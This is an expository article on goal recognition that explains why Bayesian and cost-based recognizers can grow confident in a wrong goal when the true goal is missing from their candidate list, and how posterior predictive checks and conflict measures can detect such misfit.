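# Detecting behavior that fits none of an agent's candidate goals

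## How an observer guesses a person's goal from a fixed list

Goal recognition is the problem of working out from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve. It is part of a field of artificial intelligence called plan, activity and intent recognition. Its uses include care for the elderly, tutoring software, traffic monitoring and robots that share a room with people. The observer is usually a program, and it may watch a person or another machine.

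Early systems matched behavior against a plan library, a collection of known ways to reach each goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a model of the world and a planner, which is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a given goal. The observer uses the planner to work out how someone pursuing each goal would act. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, arrived at a similar idea from psychology, while studying how people interpret one another's movements. Both groups run planning in reverse, starting from a person's actions and looking for the goal.

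### The parts of the problem

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, define a goal recognition problem by four things:

- a domain model, which lists the facts that can hold in the world and the actions that change them;
- a start state;
- a set of candidate goals;
- a sequence of observations, meaning actions that the observer saw, in order and possibly with gaps.

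In an example from Ramírez and Geffner, six lettered blocks stand in a pile, and the candidate goals are towers that spell *year*, *yeast* and *tray*. The observer sees T taken off A, R taken off E, and then T picked up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. At least one 14-move plan for *tray* contains the three observed moves in the right order, but for the other two words, every plan that does so is longer. Ramírez and Geffner keep a goal only if one of its shortest plans fits the observations, so *tray* is the only goal left.

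### The true goal has to be on the list

The method picks among three words, so it does not cover a person who is building a fourth word or who only wants the T. The blocks example leaves these cases out because the standard definitions exclude them. Pereira and colleagues require the set of candidate goals to include the correct hidden goal, and they define a solution as a nonempty subset of that set, so "none of these" is not an allowed answer. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, use a nearly identical definition and acknowledge that it "bakes into the definition the assumption" that a listed goal explains the observations. The 2009 definition is less explicit, but its phrase "the set of possible goals" implies much the same thing, since a goal outside that set would not be possible.

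A closed list is a set of candidate goals that the observer assumes contains the true one. Meneguzzi and Pereira say in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* that most goal recognition tasks have one. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered searched the literature for assumptions and found twenty common ones, including that the person has a single goal and that it never changes. They mention goals outside the known set only near the end of their survey, as an idea for future work.

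Work on language models has also used a fixed list of goals. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models a domain, a start state, some observed actions and a list of candidate goals, which averaged between two and about twenty entries depending on the domain. They asked each model to score every candidate between zero and one, with the scores adding up to one, and counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among the top scorers. The true goal is always on the list, so even high accuracy on a benchmark of this kind doesn't show how a recognizer behaves when the goal is missing.

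The assumption that the observer knows the possible goals has lasted partly because a planner needs a goal to plan for. The probabilistic method that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010 runs the planner twice for each candidate, so a list of twenty goals means forty planning problems, and the method never considers a goal that isn't on the list. Kaminka argues in a research proposal, *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, that recognition by planning removed the old dependence on a library but reinforced this assumption. The assumption does little harm where a designer can list all the goals, as with the exits of a building during a fire drill, but the goals of a person in an ordinary room are harder to list.

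### From cheapest plans to probable ones

A second weakness of the 2009 rule is that people rarely take the shortest route. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, give the example of a walker on an 11 by 11 grid with six marked goals. The walker heads for one of the six and reaches it, but by a path that is not the shortest way to any of them, so the 2009 rule rejects every goal on the list. An observer who took this result to mean that the walker's goal was missing from the list would be wrong.

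To fix this, they ranked the goals by probability and rejected none. For each goal $G$, they computed $\Delta$, the cost of reaching $G$ in a way that includes the observed actions minus the cost of reaching it in a way that does not. The odds that someone pursuing $G$ would produce those actions are then $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The bigger a detour the observed actions are on the way to a goal, the less probable they are under that goal.

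Psychologists and roboticists usually apply the same idea one action at a time. In the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times the action's value for the goal:

$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_G(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_G(s,a'))}$$

Here $s$ is the person's current situation, $Q_G(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there if the goal is $G$, and the sum is over all available actions. For a walking person, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) adds the length of the step to the distance then left to the target, and uses the negative of this total as the value. Steps that make the total shorter therefore have higher values.

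The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strictly the modeled person follows the goal. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely. As it grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Researchers often treat $\beta$ as a trait of the person. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses it as an index of how consistently an individual decides. Fisac and colleagues instead interpret it as model confidence, a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person's behavior.

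Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential rule from two requirements on choice probabilities. A better action must be more probable than a worse one, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions must be a function $\psi(d)$ of only the difference $d$ between their values. With at least three actions, the ratio of the first to the third equals the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. This gives $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$, where $d_1$ is the difference in value between the first and second actions and $d_2$ is the difference between the second and third. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d) = \exp(\beta d)$ with $\beta$ above zero.

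Pitis offers these as requirements on how an agent should choose, and does not claim that people meet them. They also fail when some of the actions are near copies of one another. Suppose a modeler splits "step north" into "step north, left foot first" and "step north, right foot first". The formula counts both, so the total probability of going north rises, although nothing about the person has changed. The modeler therefore has to consider near copies when choosing the set of actions.

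### Turning the model around

The noisily rational model runs from goals to actions. To get from actions back to goals, the observer uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate goal before seeing anything. Then it computes each goal's likelihood, the probability that the goal, together with the model of how people act, assigns to the observed behavior. In the model each action depends only on the goal and the current situation, so the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The posterior, the probability of each goal after the observations, is

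$$P(G \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) = \frac{P(G)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, G)}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, G')}$$

The closed list affects the calculation through the denominator, which sums over only the candidate goals. This ensures that their posterior probabilities always add up to one.

When the true goal is on the list, it tends to end up ranked first, though sometimes late. In the grid example from 2010, three of the six goals were the most likely up to step 3, and two were after step 7. The true goal was in neither group and became the most likely only after step 11.

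Baker and colleagues tested how closely such calculations match human judgment. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots move through simple mazes, 17 squares by 9, with three goals marked by letters. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each marked goal was. Noisily rational models reproduced the ratings closely, and the best of them let the dot change its goal along the way. This is good evidence that people divide their belief among known goals in roughly this way. The experiment provides little evidence about how people handle a missing goal, because the viewers had the same list as the model and the experimenters rescaled the ratings to sum to one. The paper does open with an example of the wider problem, in which a woman stops in the street, turns and runs back, and one possible explanation is an errand the onlooker didn't know about. One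 of the models can partly represent such an errand, since it allows a stop anywhere in the maze, but the final destination still comes from the list.

### Who pays for a wrong guess

Some agents receive an option-preservation penalty for actions that make goals harder for others to reach. The penalty takes several forms. In those that use the posterior just described, the agent weighs each goal on its list by how likely the person is to want it. If a window is not on the list, the robot receives no penalty for setting down a crate in front of it, even when this blocks a person who was walking there. The harm can also be physical. Fisac and colleagues describe a person walking toward a location the robot does not know about, a case in which the robot's predictions fail and safety may suffer.

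### A robot, two walls and a window

A small example makes these quantities concrete. A robot watches a person on a large grid. The person moves one cell at a time, north, east, south or west, and is far from all the walls. The robot's list holds two candidate goals:

- A: reach the north wall.
- B: reach the east wall.

The robot has no reason to favor either, so each has a prior of 0.5. It uses the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, and the value of an action is minus the number of steps left after it. (Fisac and colleagues also count the step itself. On this grid that would subtract the same amount from every action and change none of the probabilities.)

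If the person has goal A and the north wall is 10 steps away, a step north leaves 9 steps, a step east or west leaves 10, and a step south leaves 11. The values for north, east, west and south are therefore −9, −10, −10 and −11. Only the differences between them matter, so the robot can add 10 to each to get 1, 0, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these numbers are 2.718, 1, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 5.086. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.534 for north, 0.197 each for east and west, and 0.072 for south. If the wall were 40 steps away, the robot would add 40 instead and get the same probabilities. The person's exact position therefore doesn't affect them, as long as no wall is close enough to block a step or end the walk.

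For goal B the pattern turns to the east:

| Step | Probability under A (north wall) | Probability under B (east wall) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.534 | 0.197 |
| East | 0.197 | 0.534 |
| South | 0.072 | 0.197 |
| West | 0.197 | 0.072 |

With $\beta = 1$, the modeled person's steps are fairly random. Someone heading for the north wall steps north only a little more than half the time. With $\beta = 3$, the probability of stepping north would be 0.907, and with $\beta = 0$, every entry in the table would be 0.25.

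The person is going to a window in the west wall, which is not on the list. The robot's other assumptions are common defaults from the survey by Masters and Vered, and they hold. The person has one goal, does not change it and takes no notice of the robot, and the robot's observations are accurate. The robot also sees every step.

The person's first six steps are west, west, west, north, west, west. Each of the five steps west has probability 0.197 under A and 0.072 under B. The step north has probability 0.534 under A and 0.197 under B.

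## Why the most probable goal can be wrong and look certain

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives a likelihood of 0.000157 for goal A, the north wall, and about 0.0000004 for goal B, the east wall. Because the priors are equal, Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by the sum of the two, which gives A a posterior of 0.9975. The north wall therefore looks almost certain to be the person's goal, even though the person has taken five steps west and only one north.

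A likelihood of 0.000157 is hard to judge on its own, because any particular sequence of six steps is improbable. Even six steps straight north, the most probable sequence under A, have a likelihood of only 0.023. A better comparison is with a person who picks every step at random, who would produce any given six-step sequence with probability $0.25^6$, or 0.000244. Random walking therefore explains the six steps better than goal A does, even though A has nearly all of the posterior.

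### What normalization hides

Normalization scales the posterior to add up to one, so only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. The posterior would be the same if both likelihoods were a thousand times smaller. In the example, each step west is poor evidence for either wall. It brings the person no closer to the north wall (A) and takes them farther from the east wall (B), which makes the step $e$ (about 2.718) times more probable under A than under B. After six steps, the ratio is $e^6$, or about 403 to 1.

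If the person takes ten more steps west, the robot becomes more confident in A even though A explains the walk less and less well. The odds on A rise from 403 to 1 to about 8.9 million to 1, while A's likelihood falls from about two thirds of the random walker's to about a seventeenth.

A goal's posterior also depends on the other goals on the list. If the robot had a third candidate goal, the west wall, with the same prior as the others, its likelihood after the first six steps would be 0.0086, and A's posterior would be 0.018 instead of 0.9975. The person's behavior and A's likelihood are the same in both cases.

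Statisticians meet this problem when they choose among models that are all wrong. With enough data, the posterior tends to settle on whichever model is closest to the process that produced the data, however far away that is. It can also settle on a model before there is enough data to identify the closest one. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) revisited a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior of 0.99. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled datasets. In 35 percent of them, some version had a posterior above 0.99, but five different versions did so at least once.

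Oelrich and colleagues then worked out why the result varies so much from sample to sample in linear regression. One cause is that the models approximate the data in very different ways, so they warn that a few widely spaced models are likely to give overconfident posteriors. A list of only a north wall and an east wall is also a small set of widely spaced hypotheses, though their mathematics does not cover goal recognition.

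The swings are easiest to see when the candidates are equally bad. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, studied evolutionary trees and found that when the competing models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian selection tends to give one of them a high probability. The robot would do the same with a person walking to the southwest corner. This person is as likely to step west as south, and as likely to step north as east. Each step west or north multiplies the odds on A by $e$, and each step south or east divides them by $e$, so the odds are equally likely to rise or fall at each step. After 100 steps, there is a 62 percent chance that the robot assigns more than 99 percent probability to one of the two walls, although the person is walking away from both.

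### Two formulas based on cost

Recognizers that use planners also normalize, and they have problems of their own. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) examined two widely used formulas and distinguished a goal's score, which a formula computes for that goal alone, from its probability, which is the normalized score.

The cost-difference formula is the one that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010. Turning its odds, $\exp(-\beta\Delta_G)$, into a probability gives the score of goal $G$, and a constant $\alpha$ normalizes it:

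$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha\,\frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta\,\Delta_G)}$$

Here $O$ is the sequence of observations, $\Delta_G$ is the extra cost that the observed actions add to reaching $G$, and the priors are equal.

The cost-ratio formula comes from Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, who designed it for movement through continuous space:

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha\,\frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}$$

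In this formula, $c(G)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for $G$ from the start, and $c(G,O)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations. The score is one if the observed path lies on a lowest-cost route, and it drops as the path gets less efficient. Vered and colleagues reason that someone whose path has a much higher cost than the ideal one is "likely pursuing an alternative goal altogether". Low scores for every listed goal could therefore almost serve as a test for a missing goal. However, the last line of their algorithm divides the scores by their sum, so the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one even if every score is low.

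### When behavior gets worse for every goal

Masters and Sardina needed a definition of wasteful behavior that works when the observer does not know the goal. Their example is a cook whose candidate goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes effort if the cook wants eggs but makes sense if the cook wants potatoes, so the observer cannot call it irrational. Heating the oven helps with none of the three, so Masters and Sardina conclude that it is irrational whatever the goal is.

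This conclusion holds only if the list of goals is complete. A cook who wants to bake bread has a good reason to heat the oven, even if baking bread is not on the list. Masters and Sardina give three reasons why someone might look irrational: deception, real irrationality, and costs that the observer did not anticipate. Their reasons do not include a goal missing from the list, which would produce the same evidence.

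They define two ways in which one sequence of observations can be worse than another:

- It is *strictly less rational* if the cheapest plan that includes it costs more for every candidate goal.
- It is *uniformly less rational* if, in addition, the extra cost is the same for every goal.

Walking in a circle and returning to the same spot is uniformly less rational than staying put, because it adds the length of the circle to every route. A good recognizer's confidence should fall after this behavior, or at least not rise. But Masters and Sardina prove that if one goal is already ahead, the cost-difference formula always raises its probability after uniformly less rational behavior.

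The leading goal's probability can rise while its score falls because of the 1 in the denominator. Suppose $\exp(\beta\Delta_G)$ is 1 for one goal and 3 for another. Their scores are 1/2 and 1/4, so the leading goal has a probability of 0.667. If the person then wastes enough effort to multiply both exponentials by ten, the scores drop to 1/11 and 1/31, but the leading goal's probability rises to 0.738. Adding 1 increases a small exponential proportionally more than a large one, so at first it reduces the leading goal's score more than its rival's. As the waste grows, this difference disappears and the probability approaches 0.75.

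The cost-ratio formula fails differently, by favoring distant goals when an agent wastes effort. Wasted effort adds the same cost to every denominator, and the most distant goal's score shrinks most slowly because its numerator is the largest. With enough wasted effort, a distant goal overtakes any nearer one. In one of the paper's grid examples, an agent circles back to its starting cell twice and makes no progress toward any of the three goals, but the probability of the most distant one rises from 0.333 to 0.361 and then to 0.370.

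The formula can also leave the goal uncertain when the agent behaves well. Later in the same example, the agent has followed a shortest route toward one goal, but the formula gives that goal a probability of only 0.452. A program that acts only when a goal has a high probability might therefore never act.

### Letting confidence depend on the path

Masters and Sardina's remedy uses the cost ratio before normalization. They define the rationality measure, written here as $R$, as the best ratio that any candidate goal achieves:

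$$R = \max_{G}\ \frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}$$

If the path is a cheapest route to at least one listed goal, $R$ is one. It falls only when the path is wasteful for all of them. The self-modulating formula then uses $R$ to set $\beta$:

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha \exp(-\beta\,\Delta_G), \qquad \beta = R^{\gamma}$$

The positive constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly confidence falls. Masters and Sardina set it to 2 in their examples. Without the 1 in the denominator, an equal increase in every $\Delta_G$ cancels out, so wasted effort no longer helps the leading goal. The fall in $\beta$ then brings the probabilities closer together. To find $c(G)$, the formula needs one more planning run per goal than the older one, but the observer can do this run in advance because it does not depend on the observations.

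In the main test, an agent follows a shortest route toward goal 1 until it reaches cell $v$, then repeatedly walks in loops back to $v$. The table gives the probability of goal 1, which remains the most probable goal throughout.

| Visit to $v$ | Cost-difference formula, $\beta = 0.1$ | Self-modulating formula | $\beta$ in the self-modulating formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.165 |
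| 3 | 0.479 | 0.430 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.482 | 0.338 | 0.005 |

By the tenth visit, the self-modulating formula gives each of the three goals a probability of about a third, whereas the older formula has increased the probability of goal 1. With $\beta = 1$ the increase is smaller, from 0.969 to 0.984, because the probability was already close to 1.

A second agent also sets out toward goal 1 and reaches $v$, but then it zigzags through four more cells, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

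| Cell | Most probable goal | Cost-difference formula, $\beta = 1$ | Self-modulating formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 0.969 | 0.984 |
| $w$ | 3 | 0.984 | 0.628 |
| $x$ | 2 | 0.605 | 0.389 |
| $y$ | 1 | 0.995 | 0.602 |
| $z$ | 3 | 0.607 | 0.364 |

A robot using the older formula would be almost sure of goal 3 at $w$ and of goal 1 at $y$. With the self-modulating formula, the most probable goal changes at the same points, but its probability is much lower. At $z$ the three probabilities lie between 0.289 and 0.364. The cost-ratio formula's probabilities also become more even on this path, but at $z$ it gives the distant goal 1 the highest probability.

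These hand-built paths in a small grid are suitable for exposing a fault in a formula, but they are not evidence of how often people walk this way. *Expecting the unexpected*, the 2021 journal version by Masters and Sardina, keeps the rationality measure and the self-modulating formula. Its abstract adds that the odd results may only become noticeable when the agent is highly irrational.

The journal version also strengthens an earlier result about finding paths. An observer who uses only the person's latest position can get the same probabilities as one who uses methods that need more computation. When the observer has seen the whole path, $\Delta_G$ is normally the length of the path so far, plus the distance left to $G$, minus the original distance to $G$. The length of the path so far is the same for every goal, so with a fixed $\beta$ it cancels during normalization. Two people standing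 in the same cell therefore get the same posterior, even if one walked straight there and the other wandered for an hour. In the self-modulating formula, wandering affects the posterior only through $\beta$.

### Flatter probabilities, same list

The formula works well on loops because a loop adds the same cost for every goal. Masters and Sardina claim more broadly that strictly less rational behavior always narrows the gap between the probabilities of any two goals that the formula can tell apart. Their own example contradicts this. Between the first and second visits to $v$, the gap between goals 2 and 3 grew from under 0.02 to about 0.16, as probability moved from goal 1 to the other two. When behavior is uniformly less rational, the ratio between any two probabilities does move toward one. When the extra cost differs from goal to goal, even the most probable goal can become more probable.

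This happens to the robot. Suppose both walls were 20 steps away when the person set out. After the six steps, the shortest route that includes them takes 25 steps to the north wall and 31 to the east wall. These routes are 5 and 11 steps longer than the direct ones, and $R$ is 20/25, or 0.8. With $\gamma = 2$, the self-modulating formula sets $\beta$ to 0.64 and gives A a probability of 0.979, only slightly below the original 0.9975.

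Ten more steps west bring the two routes to 35 and 51 steps. $R$ falls to 0.571 and $\beta$ to 0.327, as intended, but A's probability rises to 0.995. The walk is now a worse route to both goals, but the number of extra steps has grown twice as fast for B as for A, and this outweighs the fall in $\beta$. A person heading for a goal that isn't on the list will often produce this pattern, since few places are equally far out of the way for every goal on it.

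A larger $\gamma$ would help here. With $\gamma = 10$, A's probability would be 0.66 after six steps and 0.51 after sixteen. But the robot's confidence would fall just as quickly for someone who made a detour and then went on to the north wall. It would also have trouble recovering, because past effort stays in $c(G,O)$ and so $R$ can't rise again during the same walk. Masters and Sardina leave for future work how to restore confidence once a person seems to be back on track.

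Masters and Sardina prove that even when the formula flattens the posterior, it ranks the goals in the same order as the cost-difference formula. They regard this as an advantage, and it is one when a person is pursuing a listed goal clumsily. But if the person's goal is not on the list, the top candidate is still wrong. A robot that weights its option-preservation penalty by these probabilities would protect the routes to both walls about equally and still give no weight to the window.

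A flat posterior is also ambiguous. Before the first step, the robot gives A and B 0.5 each because it has no evidence. After a long walk that fits neither wall, the self-modulating formula may give nearly the same probabilities. An observer can tell these cases apart only by keeping $R$ as well as the probabilities. Masters and Sardina suggest using a very low $R$ to mark an agent for extra surveillance, perhaps by a human.

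$R$ has two limits as a way to detect a missing goal. It depends on distance, so no single threshold works for every room. If the walls had been 100 steps away, the same six steps would have left $R$ at 0.95. $R$ also stays at 1 if the missing goal, such as a shelf just in front of the north wall, lies on the way to a listed goal.

An observer also can't tell from a low $R$ alone what caused it. Masters and Sardina treat $R$ as a measure of the person's rationality, but Masters and Vered later pointed out that someone who acts sensibly by their own costs can look irrational to an observer who assumes different ones. Someone with an unlisted goal can look irrational for the same kind of reason. Fisac and colleagues infer $\beta$ from the person's movements by Bayes' rule and treat a low value as a sign of a fault in the robot's model rather than of the person's irrationality.

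Another response is to replace the assumption of efficient behavior with a model learned from real examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one model per candidate goal on recorded demonstrations, including wasteful or habitual ones. In a test with six goals in a small grid, the demonstrators made needless turns and the recognizers saw 30 percent of each path. The best version scored 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from zero to one, against 0.57 for an earlier method that had learned efficient behavior. Better models of this kind should make ordinary habits look like misfit less often. But GRAIL still picks the goal whose model best matches the observed path, however low its score is.

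## Testing whether any listed goal explains the behavior

The methods described so far compare the listed goals with one another. To test whether even the best of them explains the person's behavior, an observer can compare that behavior with what would be expected under the goal. The standard Bayesian method is a posterior predictive check. The observer fits a model, uses it to simulate behavior many times, and counts how often the simulated behavior is at least as extreme as the real behavior.

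*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) traces posterior predictive checking to a 1967 paper by Guttman and credits its formal definition to Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984). Box proposed a similar check in 1980 that simulates from the prior instead of the posterior.

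### The check step by step

For the robot and the person walking to the window, the check goes as follows:

1. Fit the model. The robot has already done this by computing the posterior, which is 0.9975 for the north wall (A) and 0.0025 for the east wall (B).
2. Simulate replicated behavior. The robot draws a goal from the posterior, generates six steps with that goal's step probabilities, and repeats this 10,000 times.
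3. Choose a statistic, meaning a number that summarizes a walk. One option is the number of steps north. (The robot should make this choice before it sees the walk.)
4. Compare. The real walk has one step north, and the simulated walks have about three on average.
5. Read the tail probability, the share of simulated walks at least as extreme as the real one. About 820 of the 10,000 have one step north or none, so the tail probability is 0.082.

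In symbols, if $y$ is the observed behavior, $y^{\text{rep}}$ the replicated behavior and $T$ the statistic, the tail probability is

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

when high values of $T$ are suspicious. For the number of steps north, low values are suspicious and the inequality points the other way. Because B has so little of the posterior, simulating from A alone gives nearly the same answer, 0.080.

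The tail probability measures how unusual the walk would be if the model were right, not how probable it is that the person's goal is A. If it is very small, the model "cannot adequately generate data similar to the observed data", in the words of *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021). A larger value means only that the walk is consistent with the model, and the walk may be consistent with many other models too.

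The check needs a model that can generate behavior. The noisily rational model can do this, and the models that GRAIL trains for each goal might also work. A language model that only scores the goals on a list, as in the tests by Gusmão and colleagues, does not generate behavior.

### The statistic decides what the robot notices

A tail probability of 0.08 is weak evidence of a problem. If the person repeats the same six steps, the tail probability under A falls to 0.011, but the robot could have had much stronger evidence after the first six by counting steps west:

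| Statistic | Tail probability under A, 6 steps | Tail probability under A, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under A (suspicious when low) | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| Steps north (suspicious when low) | 0.080 | 0.011 |
| Steps west (suspicious when high) | 0.0015 | 0.000004 |

The likelihood does worst of the three, even though it measures how well A explains the walk. Under A, steps east and west are equally probable, so the likelihood depends only on how many more steps the person takes north than south. Five steps west have the same likelihood as any mix of five steps east and west. The robot would therefore miss the most obvious feature of the walk, that nearly all the steps go the same way.

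With real data too, a model can fail one check and pass another. In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed light over a distance of about seven kilometers and recorded 66 measurements. On the scale he used, 64 are between 16 and 40, and the other two are −44 and −2. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) describes two checks of a normal distribution against these numbers, taken from a textbook by Gelman and others. The model clearly fails when the statistic is the smallest measurement. When the statistic measures asymmetry in the middle of the data, the tail probability is 0.26, and Gelman and others find nothing wrong.

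The robot also has to choose which steps to count before it watches the person walk. If it counts steps west because the person went west, it would have counted steps east or south had the person gone that way, so the 0.0015 leaves out other walks that would have looked just as strange. Trying many statistics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a robot runs twenty independent checks on a person whose behavior fits the model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust for the number of checks, because each one tests a different aspect of the fit. This is reasonable for an analyst who will think about the results, but a robot that changes its behavior whenever a check fails has to control the total number of false alarms.

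One solution is to choose a statistic in advance that covers all the directions. Gelman and colleagues let the statistic depend on the model's unknown quantities, and call it a discrepancy. The robot could use the largest number of steps in any one direction other than toward the goal, which excludes north for A and east for B. The walk includes five steps west, so the observed value is five in both cases. The probability of a value this high is 0.003 under either goal, so the robot can conclude that neither wall explains the walk, whatever the posterior is.

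An observer can conclude that neither candidate goal explains the behavior without having a third to propose. Gelman and colleagues argue that an analyst can reject a model before a better one is available, just as a consumer can refuse a defective product when the shop has nothing else to sell. Some statisticians disagree and hold that one should never reject a model until there is a better one.

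Simulated data can also show where a model fails to fit. Gelman and colleagues fitted an insurer's death records with a model in which the death rate rises ever faster with age. The simulations mostly had more deaths at the oldest ages than the real records did, and Gelman and colleagues suggest that the company had screened out high-risk older customers. A robot that compared its simulated walks with the real one would likewise find that the person had gone west instead of north. This is more useful than knowing only that the model doesn't fit, but it doesn't reveal the person's goal, and a goal missing from the list is only one of several possible causes.

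### Using the same data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to judge the fit, which Johnson (2007), in *Comment*, calls the "double use" of the data. Because the model has already adapted to the data, the check tends to be conservative, raising too few alarms. For a robot, this is the more dangerous kind of error, because it may keep trusting a list of goals that doesn't explain the behavior.

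Hjort and colleagues illustrate how severe this problem can be with ten measurements from a normal distribution that has a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is centered on zero, and the discrepancy is the distance between the sample average and the mean. If the prior is wide, with a standard deviation of 5, the tail probability is close to one half for a broad range of sample averages, even some far from zero, because the posterior shifts toward the sample average and the distance looks normal. If the prior is narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior moves little and the check behaves much like an ordinary significance test. Hjort and colleagues also cite a case from Bayarri and Berger in which the tail probability was 0.409 even though the data seriously conflicted with the model.

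The robot's two-goal model has little room to adapt unless the robot also fits $\beta$ to the walk. Under A, the best fit to the six steps is $\beta = 0.336$, which describes a person who mostly wanders. This raises the tail probability for steps north from 0.08 to 0.34, but for steps west only from 0.0015 to 0.004, because even a wanderer rarely takes five out of six steps in the same direction.

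Statisticians have proposed several remedies. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) introduces two new tail probabilities, the conditional predictive and the partial posterior predictive. The partial version removes the test statistic's information from the data before fitting the model. Michael Evans argued that the only way to avoid using the data twice is to split them into two independent parts, one for fitting and one for checking. Bayarri and Berger discuss his argument in their *Rejoinder* (2000). Hal Stern, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, took the opposite side from Evans in the same exchange.

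Neither remedy helps the robot much when it counts steps north. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the partial version gives a tail probability of 0.081, because the steps west favor A over B even without the north count. If the robot splits the data, fits $\beta$ to the first six steps, and the next six repeat the pattern, the tail probability for the second part is still 0.34, because the fitted model predicts the number of steps north correctly and is wrong about something else.

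Hjort and colleagues propose calibrating the usual tail probability. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, fits the model to it and computes its tail probability, then repeats this many times. The calibrated value is the share of simulated datasets whose tail probability is at least as low as the real dataset's. If the prior and the model are right, this value is uniformly distributed between zero and one, so a value below 0.05 occurs 5 percent of the time.

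In the robot example with $\beta$ fixed at 1, calibration lowers the tail probability for steps north from 0.082 to 0.0017. A person who takes few steps north is usually heading east, so the posterior moves to B, under which few steps north are normal. A low tail probability requires few steps north while the posterior still favors A, which is rare for someone heading to either wall. Calibration involves running a simulation inside a simulation, and its result depends heavily on the prior. Hjort and colleagues consider this dependence correct because they see the check as a test of the prior and the model together.

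Defenders of the original check reply that it was never meant to have a fixed false alarm rate. Gelman and colleagues use the tail probability to measure how badly the model fits in some respect, and they care whether the misfit matters in practice. In one example, they fit a model with 200 free parameters to 250 observations. The misfit is three standard deviations above what is expected under a classical test, but only one under their own check. They argue that the predictions may still be close enough to the data for the analyst's purpose. However, a designer who wants an automatic alarm needs a known false alarm rate, which the uncalibrated check doesn't provide.

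### Surprise and conflict in Bayesian networks

Artificial intelligence researchers met the same problem in expert systems, many of which used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) gives the example of a medical program that assigns a high probability to the wrong diagnosis because the patient's disease is not in its network. A low probability for the evidence is an obvious warning sign, but like the likelihood of a six-step walk, it is hard to judge on its own. Habbema (1976) proposed marking a set of observations as surprising, where each is less probable than any observation outside the set and their total probability is small. The likelihood check in the table above applies this method to the robot and gives a tail probability of 0.20.

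Jensen and colleagues proposed a measure in 1990 that is easier to compute. For pieces of evidence $x_1, \dots, x_k$, it is

$$c = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1)\cdots P(x_k)}{P(x_1, \dots, x_k)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the evidence if its pieces were unrelated, and the denominator is its probability in the network. Symptoms of the same disease should occur together more often than unrelated symptoms would, so $c$ should be negative. A positive value alone is only weak evidence that the symptoms belong to no disease in the network, since Laskey found that $c$ is positive 55 percent of the time in one small network even though the network is correct. Large positive values are rare when the network is correct.

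This measure fails for the person walking to the window. If we treat each step as a piece of evidence and average over the two goals, we get $c = -2.3$, which means no conflict. The measure detects when pieces of evidence favor different goals, but here all six steps favor the same wrong goal, the north wall, over the east wall.

Laskey's generalization is more useful. It replaces the numerator with the probability of the evidence under any "straw model", a simple alternative that nobody has to believe but that should fit better than the main model when the main model fails. If the main model is right, the chance that the straw model makes the evidence more than $2^K$ times as probable as the main model does is less than $2^{-K}$. This is because the straw model's probabilities for all such observations add up to at most one, so the main model's must add up to less than $2^{-K}$.

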